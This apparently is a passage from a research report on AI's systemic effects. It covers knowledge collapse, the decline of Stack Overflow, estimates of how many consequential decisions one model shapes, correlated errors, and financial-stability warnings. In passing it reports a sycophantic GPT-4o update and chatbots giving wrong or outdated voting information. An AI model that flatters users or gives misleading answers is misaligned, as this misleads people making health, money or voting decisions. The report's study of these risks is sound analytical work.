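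The paradox does not hold under all assumptions. Le shows that if learning for themselves lowers people's payoffs by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the AI writes 30 percent of the text, the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.7. The gains go to those whose payoffs learning would lower most. If people can test an answer at a loss of 0.05, and learn for themselves only when it fails, the average payoff rises to 0.93. The paradox also disappeared in Collins and colleagues' simulations when people could override a failed answer and relearn.

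Le tested the staleness mechanism on small language models trained on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people. In one test, 40 percent of the people moved between model generations, and 70 percent of the training text came from the previous model. Models that also started from their predecessor's internal settings gave an outdated city for 21 percent of people, compared with at most 3 percent for models trained only on fresh text. This supports the claim that copied text carries old facts forward, but the experiment didn't test how people respond.

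Rogers' model doesn't end in collapse, because anyone who makes the effort can discover the truth alone. When reliable information to copy becomes scarce, learning independently becomes more worthwhile and some people return to it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, learning is less worthwhile when general knowledge is scarce, so a shortage leads people to learn less, which makes it worse. Which model fits a field better depends on how much a newcomer can find out without the work of predecessors, which is enough to check a shop's opening hours but not to reconstruct pathology.

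### Are people contributing less?

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly totals from the site's public data. The number of questions fell by nearly half between March 2014 and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, from 207,169 to 109,120. It then fell by 99 percent, to 969 in September 2026. The totals leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

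Stack Overflow was already shrinking, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Xue and colleagues made comparisons within Stack Overflow, and Gao and Hahn compared Reddit advice communities with the same communities a year earlier. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice with 90 hobby communities over the same months.

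| Study | Site | Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Within the site | −14% |
| Gao and Hahn | Reddit advice | A year earlier | −8.3% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Reddit advice | Hobby communities | +5.1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki's results are consistent with ChatGPT having no effect, but they rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They repeated their analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT can't have had any effect, and found changes as large as the published estimates. In communities for idle curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18 percent relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been falling that fast for years. AI-written posts don't seem to have hidden a decline in human ones, since the AI-written share rose only 2 to 3 percentage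 points more in advice communities than in hobby communities.

This is a good reason to doubt small estimates from the first months after the launch. A fall of 99 percent is much harder to explain as a continuing trend. The Reddit comparison also covers only the first six months. Over the longer period to late 2025, posts in the advice communities rose by 24 percent relative to the others. The cause is unclear, because Google began showing AI summaries and signed a licensing deal with Reddit during those years. People seem to have stopped asking other people about code, where AI is a close substitute, but not about every subject.

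Most of the questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow were easy. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. The share they classed as advanced rose from 15 to 54 percent, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7 percent. Easy questions declined most in topics that already had many answers, where another question adds little. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but this is true only of its share of questions. If their percentages hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

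The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues cite *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) for the claim that people read and write less there on topics that ChatGPT handles well. But the study found that views and edits of articles resembling ChatGPT's output hardly changed, and that a gap opened between these and other articles because activity on the others rose.

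Readership has fallen more clearly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8 percent lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation blames AI and AI search summaries. A 2026 article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that visits fell 23 percent between 2022 and 2025, but argues that AI is probably not the main cause, since younger people had already been turning from articles to short fragments. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer new editors, but these figures don't show that contributions have fallen.

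Fewer public posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) says critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance. The company has an interest in this view, but Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point. Programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it. If so, the knowledge still exists, but strangers can't use or correct it.

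### Do the assumptions of the collapse model hold?

Whether a field collapses depends on ε, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a great deal. They argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties to protect, and that many people learn out of curiosity, so they won't stop learning just because an AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree in part, noting that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive. Short experiments on how people use AI advice can't settle the matter, because habits and professional rules change over years.

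The model also assumes that everyone is alike and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap, and that some experienced people mainly work to preserve and correct what others know. They don't do this to solve their own problems, so AI advice doesn't remove their motive.

A few such people can make a large difference. In the numerical example, people added about 9.5 units to the stock of general knowledge in each generation before AI. Suppose the strong AI arrives but one person in ten keeps learning at the old rate, out of duty or curiosity. The stock then settles at about 1.5, half its earlier level, instead of draining away. People succeed 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than before AI, because the better advice makes up for the lost general knowledge.

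AI can also help people pool what they know, for instance by turning one programmer's fix into clear instructions others can follow. An extension of the model represents this by letting the community that shares knowledge grow exponentially with the AI's precision. The stock of shared knowledge still vanishes as the AI becomes extremely precise, unless the community grows fast enough. At the example's value of ε, the community would have to grow by a factor of more than about 12 with each extra unit of precision.

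The most doubtful assumption is that only people produce general knowledge. AI systems now make discoveries themselves, including new mathematical proofs, faster ways to multiply matrices and, in Kallel and El Louadi's main example, AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates without human effort. It adds a fixed amount s to the stock in every generation:

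1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ + s) + Σ²

If s is positive, the stock can no longer fall to zero. More accurate advice still discourages people and shrinks the stock, so the paper concludes that its main results still hold.

That is true of the stock but not always of welfare. The equation is the same whether new knowledge comes from an AI or from a dutiful minority. If s is a tenth of what people used to add, the example again gives a success rate of 72 percent with the strong AI, and a nearly perfect adviser would raise it to 78 percent, higher than any long-run figure without s. Further accuracy does almost no harm because so little human effort is left to discourage. The extension also holds s fixed as advice improves. If progress that improves an AI's advice also helps it make discoveries, as Kallel and El Louadi argue, the stock can grow.

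How far AI can replace human contributions depends on whether it can check its own results. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a computer can verify a proof or the result of a game, but not most claims about the wider world. An AI can't tell from old text that a new drug is causing an unexpected side effect. Somebody has to notice the side effect in a patient and report it.

Kallel and El Louadi propose testing for collapse by checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in the fields where people have stopped contributing. AI has continued to get better at programming, even though the largest public programming forum has lost most of its activity. But programming is one of the fields where AI depends least on human reports, because a program can be run to see whether it works. Fields where AI can't check its own answers, such as drug side effects, would provide a stronger test.

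## Estimating how many consequential decisions pass through one model

A shared mistake can do more damage when more decisions depend on the model that makes it. Exposure is the number of consequential decisions that one model shapes in a given period. A rough estimate multiplies six numbers:

exposure = users × requests per user × share seeking advice × share about a consequential decision × share where the advice changes the decision × one model's share of use

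Somebody has to decide what counts as consequential. The estimate here includes decisions like these:

- health: whether to see a doctor or stop taking a medicine;
- money: whether to take out a loan or move retirement savings;
- law: whether to sign a contract or contest an eviction;
- work: whether to hire someone or resign;
- voting: whom to vote for, or how to register.

Choosing a recipe doesn't count. A decision counts once, however many messages a person sends about it.

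### Filling in the numbers for ChatGPT

The number of users is the easiest figure to find. OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It had 900 million weekly users in February.

The best evidence on what people ask ChatGPT is still *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist that covered 1.58 million messages. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, and the United Nations University puts the traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day. That makes 25 messages per user per week. Use per person may have changed since, so a range of 15 to 40 is reasonable.

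The newsletter forklightning breaks the messages down by topic. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent, including 10.2 percent for tutoring, and requests for information another 21.3 percent. Advice therefore made up about 18 percent of messages if it means only guidance other than tutoring, or about 50 percent if it includes all guidance and information. The topics don't show which requests were consequential, because one of them combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care. Some advice is also counted under other topics, as when somebody asks ChatGPT to draft a resignation letter and it suggests waiting.

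The share of advice that concerns a consequential decision is therefore a guess. The table uses 0.5, 1.5 and 5 percent as the low, middle and high guesses. With the other numbers at their middle values, the average user would ask about roughly two, six or twenty such decisions a year.

Advice changes a decision only if the person would otherwise have chosen differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who was undecided in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a city council member, Nithya Raman. This could have changed her vote, but it would not have changed the vote of someone who already supported Bass.

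Experiments give a rough estimate of how often advice changes a decision. In Berger and colleagues' data, people disagreed with the AI in 22 to 49 percent of cases and then switched 20 to 34 percent of the time, so the advice changed about 4 to 17 percent of all decisions. The table's high value is above this range, at 25 percent, because many people ask a chatbot before they have formed a view.

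The last number is the share of ChatGPT use that goes through one model, since OpenAI offers several under that name. If all free users got the same default model, a flaw in it could reach up to 11 in 12 users. Every user could be affected if all the versions shared the flaw.

| | Low | Middle | High | Weekly exposure if only this number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 8.1 million |
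| Requests per user per week | 15 | 25 | 40 | 4.9 to 13 million |
| Seeking advice | 18% | 30% | 50% | 4.9 to 13.5 million |
| About a consequential decision | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 2.7 to 27 million |
| Advice changes the decision | 4% | 10% | 25% | 3.2 to 20 million |
| One model's share | 35% | 60% | 100% | 4.7 to 13.5 million |
| **Weekly exposure** | **about 230,000** | **8.1 million** | **300 million** | |

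These estimates count every decision the model changes, for better or worse. In the middle estimate, the model changes a consequential decision for the average user about once every three years. In the low estimate, it does so once a century, and in the high one, about once a month. Both extremes are hard to believe because each requires every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

If the errors in the six numbers are independent, some of them should cancel. The usual way to combine the errors is to take the logarithm of each number's ratio of high to low, square these logarithms, add them and take the square root. This narrows the range to between about 1.5 million and 45 million decisions a week. But one person's guesses may all be too high or too low for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

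Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of requests that are consequential and the share of advice that changes a decision, so a more exact count of users would hardly help. OpenAI could narrow the range much more if it classified a sample of conversations by what was at stake and later asked some of those users what they did.

### Use at work

A count of users is a poor measure of exposure because many people who use AI at work use it only occasionally. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32 percent used it a few times a week and 16 percent daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3 percent of all work hours.

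Use is also very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed more than 20,000 American workers online. The 9 percent who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. In information technology, 74 percent of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and social assistance. Multiplying the number of workers by average use would therefore overestimate exposure in hospitals and underestimate it in software companies.

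Much of this use supports decisions only indirectly. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) lists writing, research and problem-solving as the most common uses. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. This suggests that many of them still make their own judgments, though people may not notice when a summary has influenced them.

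But a request at work can affect many people. A recruiter who asks a model to rank 500 applicants sends one message but makes 500 decisions. The estimate for ChatGPT counts at most one decision per message, so it misses most of the decisions in cases like this.

### Voting advice: why two percentages can't be multiplied

Voting looks like an easier case, because there are surveys of how many people use AI and tests of its answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults in which 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of AI answers about voting logistics in an October test were wrong or outdated. The 14 percent figure in an NPR story, *AI chatbots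 are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), comes from the same test.

Multiplying the two percentages by the roughly 270 million adults in the United States suggests that AI misinformed 7.9 million of them, but that calculation has several mistakes.

The 21 percent were interested in candidates and ballot issues, whereas the 13.9 percent figure concerns matters such as deadlines and polling places. In Labow's poll, only 12 percent had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to find out how to register.

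Some people who plan to ask a chatbot about candidates may never do so. According to a Pew survey mentioned in McQue's story, about half of adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of those use them to search for information. That also comes to about 21 percent of adults, but probably not all of them looked up candidates. Other polls give quite different figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15 percent of registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had already used AI to look up election information.

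Most of the wrong answers would have done little harm. Only 5.9 percent of answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Error rates depend on what the testers count as an error. A study reported in Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) found that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Another, in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found factual errors in almost 36 percent of answers about elections.

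The test also didn't weight the chatbots by how many people use them. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* found that 70 to 85 percent of panel members who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. If ChatGPT gets 80 percent of the weight and those four share the rest, the overall rate falls from 13.9 percent to about 9 percent.

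Claude's score is also disputed. McQue reports that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers told McQue they got comparable results on the website. According to a 2024 article in the Las Vegas Sun, the developer interface and the website don't always give the same answers.

Finally, the number of people who get a potentially misleading answer depends on how many questions each person asks. The better-matched figures, 12 percent of adults and 5.9 percent of answers, give about 1.9 million people if each asks one question. If each asks three and the errors are independent, 5.4 million get at least one such answer. Neither figure estimates how many people failed to vote. Some would have checked the answer, some would have ignored it, and others would have made the same mistake without AI.

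The test questions came from Google's most popular search suggestions and covered 63 closely contested races, so they weren't a random sample of what voters ask chatbots. Penn Mediated, in a research primer on AI and civic discourse, says that automated tests have to mirror real conversations to produce meaningful results. The chatbots also refused or failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

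A sound estimate needs all the figures for the same people. Researchers could ask a random sample of voters to share their AI conversations, have election officials mark the AI's answers, and then check public records to see who registered and voted. They would also need a similar group that got its information elsewhere, because the harm from AI is the difference between the two groups. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for permanent monitoring of how AI systems affect politics in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. A single test quickly goes out of date because companies keep changing their models and sources. For instance, according to the newsletter anchorchange, OpenAI planned to start taking ChatGPT's information on registration and deadlines from the organisation Democracy Works in autumn 2026.

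### Hidden concentration

Product names don't reliably show how many people depend on one model. Other companies also build chatbots and services on the developer interfaces that the Las Vegas Sun describes. A person might get tax advice from one app, health advice from another and a job rejection from a third, without knowing that all three use the same model. A flaw in that model would affect people who have never used the developer's own chatbot, and the estimate for ChatGPT leaves them out.

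A product name can also make use look more concentrated than it is, because two people who both say they use ChatGPT may get answers from different models. To measure exposure to one flaw, researchers would need to know which model answered each request and which models have the flaw.

When a company updates a model on its own servers, all its users can get a new flaw at about the same time, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The flaw would spread more gradually if customers chose when to install each version. A company that builds on somebody else's model can reduce this risk by staying on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

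AI agents remove another safeguard, because an agent that moves savings or rejects an applicant by itself gives no one a chance to doubt its advice. For those decisions, the share in which the advice changes the decision rises from 10 percent to nearly 100. In the middle estimate, if people handed 1 percent of their consequential decisions to agents, exposure would rise by 9 percent. If they handed over 10 percent, it would almost double, to about 15 million decisions a week, with no change in the total number of consequential decisions.

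### Counting effective providers

Economists measure concentration by squaring each provider's market share and adding the squares. The result, H, is the chance that two randomly chosen requests go to the same provider. The effective number of providers is 1/H. With five equal providers, H is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one provider has 75 percent of the market, another has 15 percent and two others have 5 percent each, H is 0.59 and the effective number is 1.7.

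Evertune's figures put limits on the effective number for political questions. It is between 1.3 and 1.4 if ChatGPT has 85 percent of use, and between 1.7 and 2.0 if ChatGPT has 70 percent, however the rest is divided. So although the voting test included seven chatbots, voters were effectively relying on no more than two.

Even this count is too high if different providers make the same mistakes. Suppose that every provider's noise has the same variance and every pair has error correlation ρ. The noise in the average answer, weighted by use, is then the same as for a number of equal, independent providers given by

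1 / (H + ρ(1 − H))

When all shares are equal, this is the formula for the effective number of judges.

| Market | Independent errors | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four providers with 75%, 15%, 5% and 5% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Five equal providers | 5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Five equal brands, three of them using one model | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If a regulator split the first market equally among five providers, the effective number would nearly triple if errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found between AI judges, it would rise by less than half. Dividing the market more evenly does little to raise the effective number if the new providers build their models in the same way.

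The right value of ρ depends on the subject. If Claude and ChatGPT answered the same voting questions, at least 70 percent of Claude's mistakes were on questions that ChatGPT got right, because Claude made over three times as many mistakes. The correlation between their errors would then be at most about 0.47. But chatbots that search the web can pick up the same mistake from one page. Schaul and Duncan tested six chatbots on more than 3,000 voter guides and found that errors often came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly written by AI.

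The proportion of users a particular flaw would reach is the combined market share of every provider whose model has it, which the effective number doesn't show. In the first market, a flaw found only in the leading model reaches 75 percent of users, and one found in the top two models reaches 90 percent.

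## How large the losses from shared mistakes could be

By the middle estimate, ChatGPT changes a million consequential decisions in less than a day. If each of a million decisions has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, 10,000 errors are expected. As with the doctors who followed one adviser, correlation changes only the spread around that number:

standard deviation = √(N × e(1 − e) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

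With N = 1,000,000 decisions and an error rate of e = 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 100 if the errors are independent. If the correlation between any two errors is only ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950.

Such a small correlation matters because there are so many pairs of decisions. The variance of the total has one term for each decision and two for each pair. The million terms for single decisions are 0.0099 each and add up to 9,900. Each pair term is a hundredth of that size, but there are almost a trillion of them, and they add up to 99 million.

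A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise. Suppose the million decisions cover 100 kinds of question, with 10,000 decisions of each kind, and a model gives the same answer to every question of the same kind. It has a 1 percent chance of getting each kind wrong, independently of the others. Errors on the same kind of question are then perfectly correlated, but only about one pair of decisions in 100 is of the same kind, so the average correlation is 0.01. The model has a 37 percent chance of making no errors, a 37 percent chance of making 10,000, and an 8 percent chance of making 30,000 or more. If errors on all the decisions were independent, it would nearly always make between 9,700 and 10,300.

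The standard deviation still doesn't show how bad the worst case is. These three patterns all have an average of 10,000 errors and a correlation of 0.01:

| Source of the errors | Usual number | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of question, each all right or all wrong | 0 or 10,000 | 30,000 or more, about once in 13 times |
| A rare flaw that makes 10 percent of decisions wrong | 8,900 | 100,000, about once in 83 times |
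| A rare flaw that makes every decision wrong | 9,900 | 1,000,000, about once in 9,900 times |

At a million decisions a day, the disaster in the last row happens about once every 27 years. Until then, the daily totals look just like those of independent errors, so a few years of good results can't rule it out.

### When the spread matters

The spread hardly matters when losses are small and each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur. Suppose an insurer has a million customers, each with a 1 percent chance of claiming $100 because of bad advice, so it expects to pay $1 million. If the errors follow the first pattern, it will pay $3 million or more about one time in 13, which a large insurer can afford. If each claim is for $100,000, the same bad outcome costs at least $3 billion, which could exhaust the insurer's reserves and leave customers unpaid.

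Correlation between errors raises the expected harm when each further error does more damage than the last. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the expected harm.

For example, suppose each error puts one person in hospital, and there are 15,000 spare beds. Independent errors would almost never fill them. In the first pattern, the beds run out about a quarter of the time, and on average about 2,300 patients go without a bed.

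A shared adviser may still be better if it is more accurate. If it halves the chance of getting each kind of question wrong, the expected number of patients falls from 10,000 to 5,000, and on average about 600 of them have no bed. Independent errors at the old rate do less harm only if going without a bed adds more than about eight times the harm of the original error.

A mistaken belief that a bank is unsafe can become true if enough depositors share it and withdraw their money. Suppose a sound bank has many depositors with equal balances and enough cash to repay 5 percent of them. If 1 percent withdraw for separate mistaken reasons, the bank can repay them all. If 10 percent withdraw at once because a widely used model wrongly rated the bank as unsafe, the bank runs out of cash and has to sell assets at a loss. The other depositors then have a good reason to withdraw too.

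Irreversible choices are also worse when everyone makes the same ones. If the farmers in one region uproot an old variety of olive tree on bad advice, they can later get cuttings from another region, unless the farmers there followed the same advice.

But harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. If a faulty app makes 100,000 people file their taxes late, the tax office may well waive the penalty. It is less likely to waive it for one person who misread the deadline.

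### How long a mistake lasts

The loss also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and how long the repair takes. If people check a random share of the decisions, then on average

wrong decisions = 1/(share checked × chance of noticing) + wrong decisions per day × days to repair

Suppose a flaw causes 10,000 wrong decisions a day, and people check one decision in 10,000 and notice the mistake half the time. About 20,000 wrong decisions, or two days' worth, pass before anyone notices. If the repair takes another three days, the total is about 50,000.

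The best argument for a common adviser is that a single repair can fix a shared flaw for everyone. If the 10,000 daily errors had separate causes, no single repair would stop them, and they would add up to 3.65 million in a year. A shared flaw would have to last all year to do as much damage. OpenAI, for example, reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update for everyone within about five days of first releasing it. This comparison somewhat overstates the common adviser's advantage, because a model has more than one flaw and updates can add new ones.

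Shared mistakes can be harder to notice. A hospital may discover a problem because its patients do worse than those of other hospitals. If all the hospitals follow the same flawed advice, none stands out. People also have less reason to check an answer when every source agrees with it.

Fewer people may also be able to check. If a lack of practice cuts the chance of noticing the mistake from 50 to 5 percent, the total rises from 50,000 to 230,000. If the checkers ask the same model, they may not notice the mistake until its consequences become obvious.

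### Losses that have happened

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike found and withdrew the fault quickly, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand.

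AI may make rushed updates more common. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) explains that AI models can find and exploit software flaws faster, so firms will have to fix them faster. The committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system, judged that faster patching could cause errors and outages across connected services.

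In September 2003, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues warned in a report that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because one flaw could expose most of the world's computers. That January, the Slammer worm had infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software, reaching most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. A company can therefore correct a shared error for everyone at once only if it controls installation, as AI developers do for models on their own servers.

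The report was controversial partly because its publisher was a trade association that included Microsoft's competitors. Geer lost his job at a security firm whose clients included Microsoft. A more substantial objection was that an organisation with several operating systems has to learn to secure all of them. In 2009, the computer scientists Birman and Schneider argued for keeping a common system but automatically varying its copies, for instance by arranging each computer's memory differently, which makes it harder to use the same attack on every computer. But Windows already varied its memory layout in 2024, and CrowdStrike's update still crashed it.

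In August 2007, similar models contributed to heavy losses among funds that used statistics to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. Khandani and Lo reconstructed a simple version of the funds' strategy and found that it lost about 6.9 percent from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.9 percent on 10 August. With the borrowing they considered typical, a fund would have lost more than a quarter of its money over those three days. The American stock market rose on the first two of them.

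Khandani and Lo's explanation was that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell as well. The funds had underestimated how many others would need to sell the same shares, but the rebound suggests that their models hadn't been badly wrong about the shares themselves. Only funds that could wait, instead of selling to repay their lenders, recovered most of their losses.

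None of these losses came from AI advice. They show that shared systems can cause large losses within hours or days, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people remember disasters more than the years without one.

### What financial authorities say about AI

Financial authorities have recently said more about how AI could cause shared losses than about how large those losses would be. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes the most direct route, in which a weakness common to widely used models leads many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The newest assessment, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, warns that advances in AI are connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

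The Bank is also concerned about AI agents that act without waiting for a person. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. In its November assessment, the Bank added that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if each agent worked as intended, much as in 2007.

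The Bank considers firms' use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 percent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many decisions the agents make or how many firms use the same model.

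Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warns, in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, that without early action, future instability could be "faster, more correlated, and harder to manage". The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is most immediately concerned about cyberattacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, stressed the importance of resilience at technology providers that many firms share, according to a press release (FSB, 2026). An IMF post from May, reprinted by the business association EACCNY, describes cyber risk as increasingly a matter of correlated failures in shared systems.

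A cyberattack on a shared provider and bad advice from a shared model need different defences. A bank can switch to a backup provider when the first one stops working, but having a backup doesn't help if the bank never suspects that its model's credit scores are wrong.

The authorities also lack the data to estimate the losses. In October 2025 the FSB said dependence on outside providers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor, partly because little data was available, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). For now the authorities rely heavily on simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen selloffs.

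*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to compare language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved unpredictably and differed from one another. This is some evidence against assuming that language models will always act in unison, although a simulated run can't show what real depositors would do with an AI's advice.

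### The "Cognitive Debt" model

Losses could also build up unseen while everything seems to be going well. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models this with two quantities for each person. Cognitive capital is the ability to reason and check without AI. Cognitive debt is the stock of work done with AI that the person couldn't reproduce or correct alone. They change as follows:

- new capital = (1 − δ) × old capital + learning from unaided work + gain from practice
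- new debt = (1 + r) × old debt + debt from new AI use − debt repaid through practice

Here δ is the rate at which skills fade and r is the rate at which debt grows by itself. Dividing everyone's debt by everyone's capital gives a ratio, Ω, which Meng calls leverage. The chance of a crisis in any period is

1 − exp(−λHΩᵞ)

where H is the same measure of market concentration as before, and λ and γ are constants. In a crisis, people have to do without reliable AI, and the loss is the amount by which the exposed debt exceeds society's capacity to check AI's work.

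In quiet periods, people see no failures, so they lower their estimate of the risk and hand more work to AI. This raises both leverage and the real risk. After a crisis, people under pressure to keep up their output may even repair AI's mistakes with more AI. Meng takes the idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm periods encourage the borrowing that causes financial crises.

Meng's results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, debt grows by 10 percent per period and skills fade by 4 percent. Without any new AI use, learning or practice, those two rates would almost quadruple leverage in ten periods. Meng argues that gaps in knowledge make later learning and error-checking harder, which is plausible, but offers no data to support the 10 percent. The proof that leverage keeps rising in quiet periods also leaves out practice, although people in the model choose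 to do some, and enough of it could make leverage fall.

Meng also concludes that expected losses are convex, meaning they accelerate as leverage rises. This is partly built into the model, because the loss is zero until debt exceeds the capacity to check. Meng also assumes that the chance of a crisis rises with leverage without ever slowing down and that it levels off at 100 percent, which can't both be true. In the formula above, the rise does slow down at high leverage, but a sign error in the proof hides this. Losses still accelerate near the point where debt begins to exceed the capacity to check, so a narrower version of the claim holds.

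The model probably also exaggerates the benefit of having more AI companies, because H treats different companies' errors as independent. If a market where one provider has 75 percent of use were instead split equally among five, the probability of rare crises would fall by about two thirds in the model, but by less than a third if H allowed for an error correlation of 0.4.

Meng acknowledges that the size of the problem is an open question. Among other evidence, Meng cites an experiment in which consultants who used AI did worse than others on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows people relying too much on AI in a single task, but it does not show that they lose skill over years. Meng proposes regular professional exams without AI as one remedy, and these would also help measure whether such a loss is happening.
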